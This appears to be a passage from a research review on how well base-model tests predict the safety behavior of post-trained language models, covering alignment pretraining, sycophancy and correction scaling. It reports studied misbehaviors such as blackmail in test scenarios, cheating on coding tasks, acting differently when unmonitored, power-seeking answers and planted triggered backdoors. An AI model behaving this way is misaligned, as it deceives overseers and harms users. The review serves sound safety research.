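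The finished models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' two-choice scenarios, with the aligned version best and the misaligned version worst. The differences were smaller than among the 6.9B models, and smaller still on the held-out questions.

That order did not hold on seven tests of chat behavior. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five of them. The aligned version did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned version did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the version with no added documents. On agentic tests, which included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

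OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may mainly make alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them acts. This would fit the 6.9B result in which misaligned text improved the post-trained model. In both studies, the misaligned documents helped on some measures, although a developer would have expected them to do harm.

#### Why the results differ

| | 6.9B models | Model similar to o4-mini |
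|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | About 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Throughout training, or late | After pretraining |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and RL, with no safety data |
| Main tests | Two-choice scenarios | Two-choice scenarios, chat and agentic tasks |

Dose and stage probably explain less than they first seem to. The 6.9B models with synthetic text in the final billion tokens had 500 million tokens of it, not much more than the larger model's 340 million, and their misalignment rates after post-training were still 30 points apart. However, the larger model's dose was probably much smaller relative to everything it had learned.

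The choice of test seems more important. Both studies found an effect in the same direction on the two-choice scenarios, even though one used DPO and the other RL. The disagreement arises on chat and agentic tests, which the 6.9B models were too weak to take in any realistic form. A model may learn from thousands of documents which option an AI is supposed to pick, without this changing what it does when it isn't given options.

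The 6.9B experiment is better evidence that pretraining text causes differences in later answers, because the researchers controlled the data from the beginning. The o4-mini experiment provides more evidence on whether those answers predict behavior that matters, but it doesn't show how ordinary safety training would have affected the differences. Its final scores alone also can't show whether RL erased a difference in agentic behavior or the documents never created one. Geodesic Research, which ran the 6.9B experiment, has since acknowledged that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under production post-training.

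#### A gap that persists while the level changes

A third experiment found that only some differences persist, even within the same models. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) started from a 120-billion-parameter base model. It midtrained four versions on documents based on Anthropic's constitution, which states the values the company wants its models to have, and a control version on ordinary text only. It tested all five after midtraining, after SFT, and after further training on school maths.

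The versions with constitutional documents chose blackmail less often than the control at every stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. The early test would therefore have predicted this gap to within about one percentage point. It would have been a poor predictor of how often the models later chose blackmail, because SFT made all of them more likely to do so.

On three other tests, the constitutional versions had an advantage after midtraining that disappeared after SFT. These measured whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unmonitored, whether it gives in to pressure from a user, and how it resolves conflicts between values. Cho and colleagues suggest that midtraining affects a model's default behavior more durably than its resistance to pressure. If so, tests of default behavior would better predict post-trained behavior, but developers often care most about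 tests under pressure. The post-training in this experiment was far smaller than a commercial recipe and included no DPO or RL.

### Differences that instruction tuning hides

Base models that differ greatly can look the same after post-training, because it brings all their test scores close to zero. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared 1.7-billion-parameter models with standard and safety-focused pretraining data. For the safety-focused data, they rewrote harmful web text to explain its risks, and added educational texts about ethics and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. They also inserted a tag in unsafe passages so that the model would learn to recognize them.

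They measured how often each model produced harmful content, using unfinished harmful texts for the base models and ordinary requests after post-training.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning with safety examples | Near zero | Near zero |
| After further fine-tuning on school maths | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The choice of base model had no apparent effect on the test after instruction tuning, but a small amount of harmless maths training then undid most of the standard model's safety, and the two models were again about 30 points apart. In this case, the base-model test was a better predictor of how well safety would last than of the rate immediately after post-training.

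Instruction tuning can make a difference between two base models hard to detect without removing it. Suppose it divides both models' odds of a harmful response (the share of harmful responses divided by the share of harmless ones) by about 150. The rates of 44% and 11% then become 0.5% and 0.08%. The standard model's odds are still about six times as high, but a test with a few hundred prompts would be unlikely to detect this. The measured ratio between the two models' odds was 6.4 before instruction tuning and 6.9 after the maths training. The close agreement may be a coincidence, since the two stages used different prompts and there are only two models.

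The post-training also wasn't identical across models, because the researchers added some tagged examples to the instruction data of the models that had seen tags in pretraining. The 8.4% also depends on using the tags, since changing the text alone reduced the rate after maths training only to 20.0%.

#### Four starting times

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of safety data but varied when they introduced it. They pretrained 1.7B-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text judged safe and introducing the safety data at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. They tested each model as a base model, after the same instruction tuning, and after maths fine-tuning.

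With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started getting safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe text. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After maths fine-tuning, starting at 20% gave the best result, and starting at 60% no longer had the same advantage. Testing the base models would have identified the 20% start as a good choice, but couldn't have shown that its benefit would last better than that of the 60% start.

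The best time to start adding safety data also depended on how the model generated its answers. When Sam and colleagues discarded candidate answers for which the model predicted that the unsafe-content tag would come next, adding safety data from the start was best at all three stages. A safety forecast therefore has to specify how the finished model will generate answers as well as the recipe. The experiment can't fully isolate the effect of timing, because models that started earlier also trained on more safety data, although the safest models weren't simply those that trained on the most.

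#### Evidence that base-model differences don't always return

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of values, to about 10% of pretraining documents. Different versions had the reflections throughout pretraining, only near the end, at both times, or not at all. The researchers gave every model the same SFT, then trained it further on chemistry lessons. After the chemistry training, compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection.

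On two-choice moral dilemmas, however, the models trained on reflections throughout pretraining kept their lead after the chemistry training. Constitutional midtraining gave a similar result, with some behaviors lasting and others not. The results could differ from those of Maini and colleagues because their pretraining documents included explicit refusals, or because the later fine-tuning used different material.

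Tests of a base model's current behavior may miss some differences entirely because those differences depend on how the model responds to later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment fine-tuning, depending on which description of desired behavior their midtraining documents discussed. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, early reflections on the moral dilemmas helped only when the SFT examples expressed the same values in a similar style. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether midtraining effects hold up under other post-training conditions.

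### From small models to large ones

Developers would like to run these experiments on small models and extrapolate, as they do with ladders for capabilities, but results from Minder and colleagues give a reason for caution. Compared with standard pretraining, adding reflections from the start reduced risky choices in the moral dilemmas by about 2 percentage points in a 1.7B model pretrained on 100 billion tokens, and by about 18 points in a 3B model pretrained on 500 billion. From the smaller experiment alone, the method would have seemed barely effective. However, with only two scales and one configuration at each, the increase doesn't establish a trend.

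Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, built a longer ladder from the Qwen2.5 base models, with seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Instead of predicting a rate, he measured how much training each model needed to bring an unwanted behavior down to a fixed target. He calls this the *alignment burden* and models it as

B(N) = a · N^α,

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant and α is the exponent. He treats each behavior separately, because some may become harder to correct as models grow while others become easier.

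Every model got the same corrective training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The burden is the number of training examples at which the model first meets the target and still meets it at the next check. If it fails after 64 examples but passes after 128 and at the following check, the burden is between 64 and 128. The model also has to stay within 2 points of its original MMLU score, so corrections that damage its general ability don't count.

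Training on one example takes compute roughly proportional to N, so an exponent of 1 in compute means that models of every size need the same number of examples. If the exponent is below 1, larger models need fewer examples, and the correction takes a shrinking share of a compute budget that grows in proportion to model size. With α = 0.48, a model ten times as large needs about three times as much corrective compute but only 30% as many examples.

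The intervals below are wide enough to allow for testing five cases at once.

| Behavior | Target rate | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | 10% | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Choosing power-seeking or similar answers | 5% | Between 37% and 48%, no clear trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 55% | 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 |
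| Planted hidden behavior, trigger known | 10% | Near 100% at every size | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Planted hidden behavior, trigger unknown | 10% | Near 100% at every size | Not estimable | – |

The exponent for agreeing with the user includes two extra runs at 72B, which Canale added because the single planned run gave erratic results. Without the extra runs, the exponent is 0.89, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.27. The hidden-behavior tests used instruction-tuned models up to 14B, so they aren't evidence about base models. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size, but without the trigger the behavior persisted after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

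Only the first two exponents are clearly below 1. In a smaller replication on Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, the exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for power-seeking and similar answers. The 0.30 estimate depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during correction to meet the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20).

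Canale also reanalyzed public data on the compute needed to make small text classifiers robust to attack. That compute grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The estimate may be too low because the smaller classifiers went through more rounds of training than the larger ones.

#### Effort compared with rates

The sycophancy result shows that a model's base rate can be a misleading guide to how much training it needs. The untrained 72B model agreed with the user's stated view 96% of the time, far more than the smallest model. Judging by the base rate alone, a developer would have expected this model, the largest, to be the hardest to correct. Yet two of its three runs met the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the 14B and 32B models needed.

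Effort may be more useful for extrapolation because, unlike a rate, it has no ceiling, and because it directly measures how a model responds to training, which tests of a base model's current behavior do not.

But effort curves can bend too. Suppose the burden comes from two kinds of failure and equals 10 · N^0.2 + N^1.2, with N in billions of parameters. It is 11 at 1 billion, 32 at 10 billion and 276 at 100 billion. A straight line through the first two points on logarithmic axes predicts only 91 for the third. The prediction is too low because the faster-growing failure contributes little in small models but dominates in large ones. Canale proves that any sum of power laws with different positive exponents curves upward on these axes, so extrapolating from small models with a straight line will underestimate the burden of larger ones.

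His data show signs of such a curve. When he fitted only models with 3B parameters or more, the exponent for false answers rose from −0.05 to 0.18, and the one for power-seeking and similar answers rose from 0.48 to 0.71. By 72B, both local slopes may be close to 1, although the estimates are imprecise.

The exponent also depends on the choice of target. The largest untrained model chose false answers 12% of the time, so it needed little correction to reach the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's initial rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. Large models' better starting point could therefore explain most of their apparent advantage on this test. In the same check, the exponent for power-seeking and similar answers changed only from 0.48 to 0.44, because those models all started at similar rates.

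The corrective training also used the same two-choice format as the tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that format. It targeted the measured behavior directly, whereas a normal post-training recipe tries to improve many behaviors at once, and training on one can affect another. In Canale's experiments, training against false answers reduced power-seeking and similar answers by 16 percentage points on average, while training against sycophancy barely changed either. Adding up separately measured burdens would therefore overestimate the effort for some combinations of behaviors, and a developer would still have to run the full recipe on several model sizes to measure by how much.

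## One base model under different post-training recipes

Tice et al. and OpenAI each gave several base models the same post-training. Applying several recipes to one base model instead shows how much of a finished model's behavior a base-model test could predict at best, because the test result is the same whichever recipe follows.

### The limit on a base-only forecast

Suppose a developer post-trains two base models using three recipes, then measures a capability and the rate of an unwanted behavior. The numbers are invented.

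| Outcome | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score, base model A | 60 | 62 | 64 | 62 |
| Capability score, base model B | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 |
| Rate of the behavior (%), base model A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Rate of the behavior (%), base model B | 14 | 34 | 54 | 34 |

A forecast that uses only the base model has to give the same number for all three recipes, and the best such number is the base model's average. The most it can explain is therefore the share of the variance that lies between base models:

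share = Σ n_b(ȳ_b − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here y is the outcome for one finished model, ȳ is the average of all outcomes, ȳ_b is the average for base model b, and n_b is the number of recipes applied to it. For the capability, both base-model averages lie 5 points from the overall average of 67, so the numerator is 6 × 5² = 150. The denominator is 166, so the share is about 90%. For the behavior, the numerator is 6 × 2² = 24 and the denominator is 1,624, so the share is about 1.5%. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the share, which is 0.95 for the capability and 0.12 for the behavior.

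Yet base model B has the higher rate of the behavior under every recipe. A developer who had already chosen a recipe could therefore use a base-model test to correctly pick A, but that choice would lower the rate by only 4 points, while changing the recipe could move it by 40. An experiment with a single recipe can't measure the recipe's larger effect, because the recipe never varies.

The share also depends on which models and recipes are in the table. If base model B's rates were 50, 70 and 90, the share would be 60%. A behavior such as sycophancy therefore has no single share that applies to all models.

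### How much a model yields, and on which questions

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how readily 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages yield to users. A lineage is the training path from early pretraining to one released model, and several of the 30 share the same base model.

Each trial begins with a short first-person story. In one, the narrator bakes cookies with peanuts for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answers. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer without naming an alternative, or makes a neutral remark. Finally, the researchers measure the probability that the model's second answer is "wrong".

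They call the main measure *capitulation*. Averaged over both planted answers, it is

capitulation = P(switch | opposing opinion) − P(switch | neutral remark).

The neutral remark matters because models also switch without pressure, as Olmo 3 7B did 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage. The finished base model had a capitulation score of 0.54, meaning that an opposing opinion raised its chance of switching by 54 percentage points. A second measure, *deference*, is how much the model's probability of answering "wrong" changes when the user says "wrong" instead of "acceptable". For the same base model, the average change was 84 percentage points.

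The average over 240 stories is the *amount* of yielding. The effect on each separate story gives the item-level pattern. To see how well an earlier checkpoint predicts a released model's pattern, Huang and Cai compare two regressions on stories left out of the fit. The first uses only the checkpoint's answers without pressure. The second also uses the effect of pressure on the checkpoint. The score is

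I = 1 − (squared error of the second regression) / (squared error of the first).

If the checkpoint's unpressured answers leave a squared error of 100 and adding its response to pressure lowers the error to 85, then I is 0.15. The released model itself would score 1.

### The amount usually comes before post-training

In most lineages, the base model already capitulated before post-training. When the behavior first appeared depended on the training data. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when text containing instructions entered the data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first available checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B's score stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

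Post-training raised capitulation in some models and lowered it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in capitulation between the base and released models was 0.11. Applied to the same Olmo 3 7B base model, the Instruct recipe lowered capitulation and the Think recipe raised it, each by about 0.15 or less.

A small median change doesn't show that base models' amounts predict released models' amounts. If most base models scored within 0.1 of each other, changes of 0.11 could easily reorder them. Huang and Cai don't report a correlation between the two amounts across lineages. They do publish capitulation scores on a second set of questions, about factual claims, for ten released models built on four base models. They tested each model both with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and with its own chat template, the special markers that separate turns in a conversation.

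| Base model | Base, plain labels | Released, plain labels | Base, chat template | Released, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.50, 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.49, 0.56 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.35 | 0.29, 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29, 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | 0.13, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.12, 0.22, 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.23, 0.37, 0.31 |

The share of variance between base models, calculated from these scores, is 91% with plain labels and 86% with the chat template. With ten models in four groups, chance alone would give about a third. These results look more like the invented capability than the invented behavior, but the Olmo and Llama models went through different recipes, which may explain part of the share. Among the six Llama models from the three developers that post-trained both sizes, the share falls to 39% with plain labels and 54% with the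 chat template, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Even a high share is only an upper limit, and the base models' scores explain much less. They correlate with the released models' scores at 0.71 with plain labels (half of the variance) and 0.16 with the chat template (about 3%). Four base models are far too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast suggests that base models can differ in ways that affect later sycophancy but that a direct test of sycophancy misses.

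### The item-level pattern forms during post-training

Which stories make a model yield to an opposing opinion is much less predictable than how much it yields overall. The table shows how well four sources predicted the stories for each released model. A *sibling* is a model trained from the same base with a different recipe.

| Released model | Base model | Best sibling | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint |
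|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The base model never scored above 0.15, while its DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. Results on factual claims were similar, although the base model reached 0.30 in one case. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model are both built on Llama 3.1 8B. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in the Instruct model.

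The DPO figures are less impressive than they look because only RL remains after DPO, and it may change little. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the final RL update changed the weights 45 times less in Tülu 3 70B than in the 8B version. A developer would learn more from the SFT figures, which show that the pattern is nearly complete after SFT in the two Think models and about half formed in most of the others.

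Duan found the opposite for maths, where independent training runs on one base model improved on largely the same problems. Those runs all rewarded correct answers, whereas general post-training recipes may differ greatly in what makes a model yield or stand firm on a particular story.

#### How much the base model could determine

A sibling's pattern is an imperfect measure of the base model's influence because it also reflects the sibling's own recipe. Suppose two siblings' patterns share a part inherited from the base model, and each adds a part from its own recipe that is unrelated to the other's but equal in variance. If the shared part accounts for a share s of each pattern's variance, the siblings' correlation is s, and one explains s² of the variance in the other. A sibling score of 0.19, as for Tülu 3 8B, would then mean that the base model determines about 44% of the pattern, while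 the base model's measured response to pressure explains 3%.

That calculation is rough, but it shows that low scores for the base model's behavior don't prove that the base model has little influence. The scores also exclude what unpressured answers can predict. In the lineages Huang and Cai examined in detail, those answers alone explained 30% to 45% of the released model's pattern at some pretraining checkpoints. Excluding this part makes sense when studying the response to pressure itself, but a developer trying to find vulnerable questions could use it.

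The experiment also has no repeated training runs. Two models trained from the same base with the same recipe but different random seeds might have somewhat different patterns too, so some of the difference between siblings could be due to chance rather than their recipes.

#### When post-training skips fine-tuning

The base model was a much better predictor for Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which were trained with RL directly from the base model. These scores combine the effects of 13 user remarks.

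| RL-Zero version | Base model's score, plain labels | Base model's score, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |

RL on maths or code has little bearing on how a model judges moral stories, so much of the base pattern survives. Training the model to follow instructions is more likely to affect how it responds to a user's opinion. The lower scores with the chat template suggest that part of the pattern depends on the format, even in models without SFT.

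#### Choosing questions for an audit

Huang and Cai also tested whether the pattern could be used to find the fifth of stories on which pressure most increased switching in Tülu 3 70B's written replies. The model's DPO checkpoint identified 90% of these 48 stories, and a sibling model from the same base identified 50%. Random selection would find 20%. An auditor who relied on such a sibling would therefore miss about half of the worst cases.

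Choosing the stories on which the model switched most often without pressure found none of the target stories, because a model that already switches often has little room to switch more. Like a negative capability correlation, this result can still be useful if the auditor knows the relationship is inverted.

### Cognitive biases that follow the base model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They scored each bias between −1 and 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing the irrelevant influence.

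Their method, *cross-tuning*, swaps the instruction data of two models. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B, an older Google model, on both Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Flan, a large collection of language tasks, using three random seeds for each combination. Similar biases in models with the same base would suggest that pretraining determined them, while similar biases in models tuned on the same data would suggest that the instruction data did.

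They measured resemblance with the *silhouette score*, which is 1 when two groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap completely. The variance shares in the table are calculated from another cluster statistic in the paper.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 bias averages | Variance share | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | about 20% | 0.066 | about 15% |
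| Instruction data | 0.028 | about 13% | 0.034 | about 12% |
| Random split | 0.014 | about 9% | 0.006 | about 9% |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The same was true of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B models that other developers had fine-tuned. But the base model accounted for only 20% of the variation in the biases, which is too little to show that pretraining determines them. Most of the variation came from random seeds, measurement noise and interactions between the base model and the data. The two base models also had different architectures, which probably made the contrast between them larger than it would be for two modern models of the same kind.

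A base model can influence a bias that measurements of the base model don't reveal. On one test of belief bias, in which a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment of an argument, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model −0.03. After each model's original instruction tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. When the instruction tuning was swapped, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models had positive ones. The base model seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, but a developer could not have predicted the difference from the base scores, which were close together and in the opposite order.

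### Misleading cues and the prompt format

Post-training had a much larger effect in a July 2026 study of misleading cues. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue towards a wrong answer. The cue could be a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, or a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model. A flip occurs when a model answers correctly without the cue but picks the suggested wrong answer with it.

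In OLMo 2 7B, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Three of the four other families also flipped more often after post-training, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 11 questions to about 5,950. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model flipped more often than its instruct version. Its developers had used earlier instruct models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may already have learned some assistant behavior.

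The base and instruct models received identical prompts, but in October three of the same researchers found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that this kind of comparison can be misleading. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When Gupta and colleagues gave both versions plain text instead, the base models often followed the cues.

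In chat format, post-training appeared to increase cue-following in four of the six families. In plain text, that increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four, and post-training significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six families. In OLMo 2, cue-following rose from 33% to 43%, a far smaller change than in the July study, and the increase was not significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of probabilities.

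#### What a little fine-tuning activates

The October study also traced cue-following to a few *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the state they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of flips, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a post-trained model hardly changed its behavior, which suggests that the mechanism existed before post-training.

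Very little training was needed to activate the tendency to follow misleading cues in chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained misleading cues. The resulting model followed such cues in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 programming examples produced roughly the same rate.

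This suggests that a developer could improve a base-model forecast with little compute by fine-tuning each base model on a few hundred neutral examples before testing it, as Tiny-SFT does for capabilities. This would remove much of the format problem, but nobody has yet tested whether it correctly ranks base models by their sycophancy after full post-training.

The full recipe would still matter. Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 start from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model, but a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model than in Tülu 3. In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the effect of cues grew during the final RL stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant, so a test after SFT would have missed that increase.

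### Why the studies seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Itzhak and colleagues' profile of 32 average biases is closer to Huang and Cai's measure of the overall amount of a behavior than to their item-level pattern, and both studies found that pretraining shaped the averages. When Itzhak and colleagues used 6,000 scenario scores instead, the base model's lead over the instruction data shrank. This fits Huang and Cai's finding that post-training has more influence on which questions bring out a behavior. Huang and Cai's scores also exclude whatever they can predict from unpressured answers, which makes the base model's contribution look smaller.

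Prompt format explains most of the apparent jump in cue-following. It also affects the item-level pattern, strongly in some models. Huang and Cai compared each model's pattern under plain labels with its pattern under a chat template. The two correlated at 0.72 to 0.96 for 11 released models, but at only 0.18 to 0.54 for six others.

The recipes also covered different ranges. The cross-tuned models were trained with SFT that adjusted a small set of added parameters, with no DPO or RL, and neither dataset aimed to correct cognitive biases. Sycophancy is more directly connected to how an assistant treats its user, which full post-training tries to shape. If one recipe had trained models to resist anchoring, the share due to the base model would probably have been smaller.

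These results are compatible with the view that the base model supplies the mechanism and some of the average tendency, while the recipe determines much of when the tendency appears. They don't show how large each contribution is, because no study has applied many full recipes to each of many base models.

### Whether internal activations predict more

A base model might contain information about its later behavior that isn't visible in its answers. Researchers have looked for this information in the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt.

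In their July study, Gupta and colleagues tried to use the base model's activations to distinguish questions on which each instruct model flipped from those on which it held firm. They measured this by *AUROC*, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen flipped question above a randomly chosen firm one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also ran the prediction on prompts without the cue, since some questions may be harder than others. Including the cue improved AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09 on average in the four families other than Qwen. The gain was larger for explicit suggestions from the user, where AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it.

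Huang and Cai added the base model's activations to their predictions of the item-level pattern. This raised the score by 0.07 for the two Olmo 3 7B models, 0.17 to 0.18 for the two 32B models, and 0.18 for Tülu 3 8B. For the 32B models, predictions from base-model behavior and activations together scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3, still well below predictions that used only the behavior of the models' own SFT checkpoints.

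Some of this gain reflects the stories more than the base model, since activations from unrelated models also helped, by up to 0.03 to 0.11 depending on the target. The estimated gains from the base models were generally larger, but their uncertainty intervals overlapped with that range or ended at its edge.

The strongest prediction comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruct models on risky financial advice or insecure code. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to hundreds of other questions for harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 100.

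Activations from the pretrained model explained 27% to 48% of the variation between questions in these ratings, and activations from the instruct model explained 22% to 52%. The pretrained model's own harmlessness ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.30 with the later ones, which explains about 9% of the variation. But the study did not control for question content. A request for help with a scam is more likely to get a harmful answer than a request for a recipe, and almost any model's activations would distinguish the two. Applying the same method to an unrelated model's activations would show how much of the prediction is specific to Qwen.

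All three studies fitted their predictors to the finished model's results on some questions, then predicted its results on the others. A developer doesn't have any of those results before post-training, so they would have to fit the predictor on one recipe or base model and apply it to another, which none of these experiments tested. The same limitation applies to Huang and Cai's behavioral scores, so even the low figures for base models may be higher than a developer could achieve in advance.

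### When the effect of post-training changes over time

A relationship between base and post-trained models can also go out of date. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability a model assigned to the participants' responses.

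Base models nearly always predicted people better than their post-trained versions did. The table shows the average gap for Qwen's instruction-tuned models, in standard deviations.

| Generation | Gap between base and instruct models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap was eight times as large in the latest generation as in the first, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Post-trained models give more predictable answers, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because their most likely answer also matched the human one less often.

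The same base-model score can therefore correspond to different post-trained scores in different years, so a law fitted to earlier models can mispredict later ones. In a hypothetical example, four generations of base models score 50, 52, 54 and 56 on human-likeness, and post-training lowers those scores by 1, 2, 6.5 and 8 points. The finished models score 49, 50, 47.5 and 48. A line through the first two finished scores predicts 51 and 52 for the next two models, but both are less human-like than the first two.

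The law might still rank models correctly within one generation if post-training lowers all their scores by similar amounts. Predicting the scores themselves would require a term for the recipe, or at least for the release date, and four generations from one developer are too few to estimate how that term will change. It could also change direction. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, and on tasks it had not seen in training, it predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did.
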